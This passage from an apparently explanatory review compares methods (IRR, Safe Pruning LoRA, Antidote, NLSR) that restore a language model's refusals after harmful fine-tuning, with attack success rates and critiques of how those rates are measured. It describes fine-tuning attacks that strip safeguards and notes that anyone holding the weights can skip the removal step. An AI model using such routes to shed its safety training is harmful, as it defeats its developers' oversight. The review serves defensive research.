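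| Safe Pruning LoRA, general instructions | Successful attacks | 80.8% | 7.2% | 24.3 | 25.3 |

The task scores for IRR are accuracy, and those for Safe Pruning LoRA are ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The last two rows show results after training on data that included 100 harmful examples.

The comparison with Antidote isn't quite fair. IRR and Safe Pruning LoRA start from a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests, so removing the right changes restores strong refusals. For Antidote, Huang and colleagues did their own, much lighter safety training on a base model, which left less to recover.

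None of these results shows that harmful knowledge is gone. Wu and colleagues choose weights by their importance for refusals, so IRR is explicitly a method for restoring refusals. Ao and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, a test that can't distinguish removing knowledge from refusing to share it. They also had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.2 to 1.2 on the dialogue task. This supports the main result, but another of their tables gives an average of 0.79, which is below the scale's minimum.

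*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces damaged neurons with ones from a safer reference model. On Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for sentiment, average harmfulness fell from 61.1% to 22.8%, and accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.1%. Restoring safe weights may work better than removing harmful ones, but no experiment has compared NLSR with Antidote on the same model.

### The case for repeating the removal

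Fine-tuning can bring a behaviour back regardless of what was pruned beforehand, which is a good argument for a removal step after every fine-tuning. Such a step doesn't depend on predicting how the next customer's data will affect the model. In the Antidote experiments, two defences that act during fine-tuning lost nearly all their effect at the highest learning rate, with 77.3% and 78.5% unsafe answers against 79.8% for no defence. Antidote, which acts after fine-tuning, reduced the rate to 68.8% and added about two and a half minutes to 47 minutes of fine-tuning. IRR can compute its importance scores once on the original model and reuse them for every customer.

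These papers report only one round of removal, not repeated rounds on the same model. Antidote would zero more weights each time, so its accuracy losses could add up. IRR and Safe Pruning LoRA should be less prone to this, because they move the model back towards a fixed original. All of these methods depend on the company controlling the last step, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model and leave the removal out.
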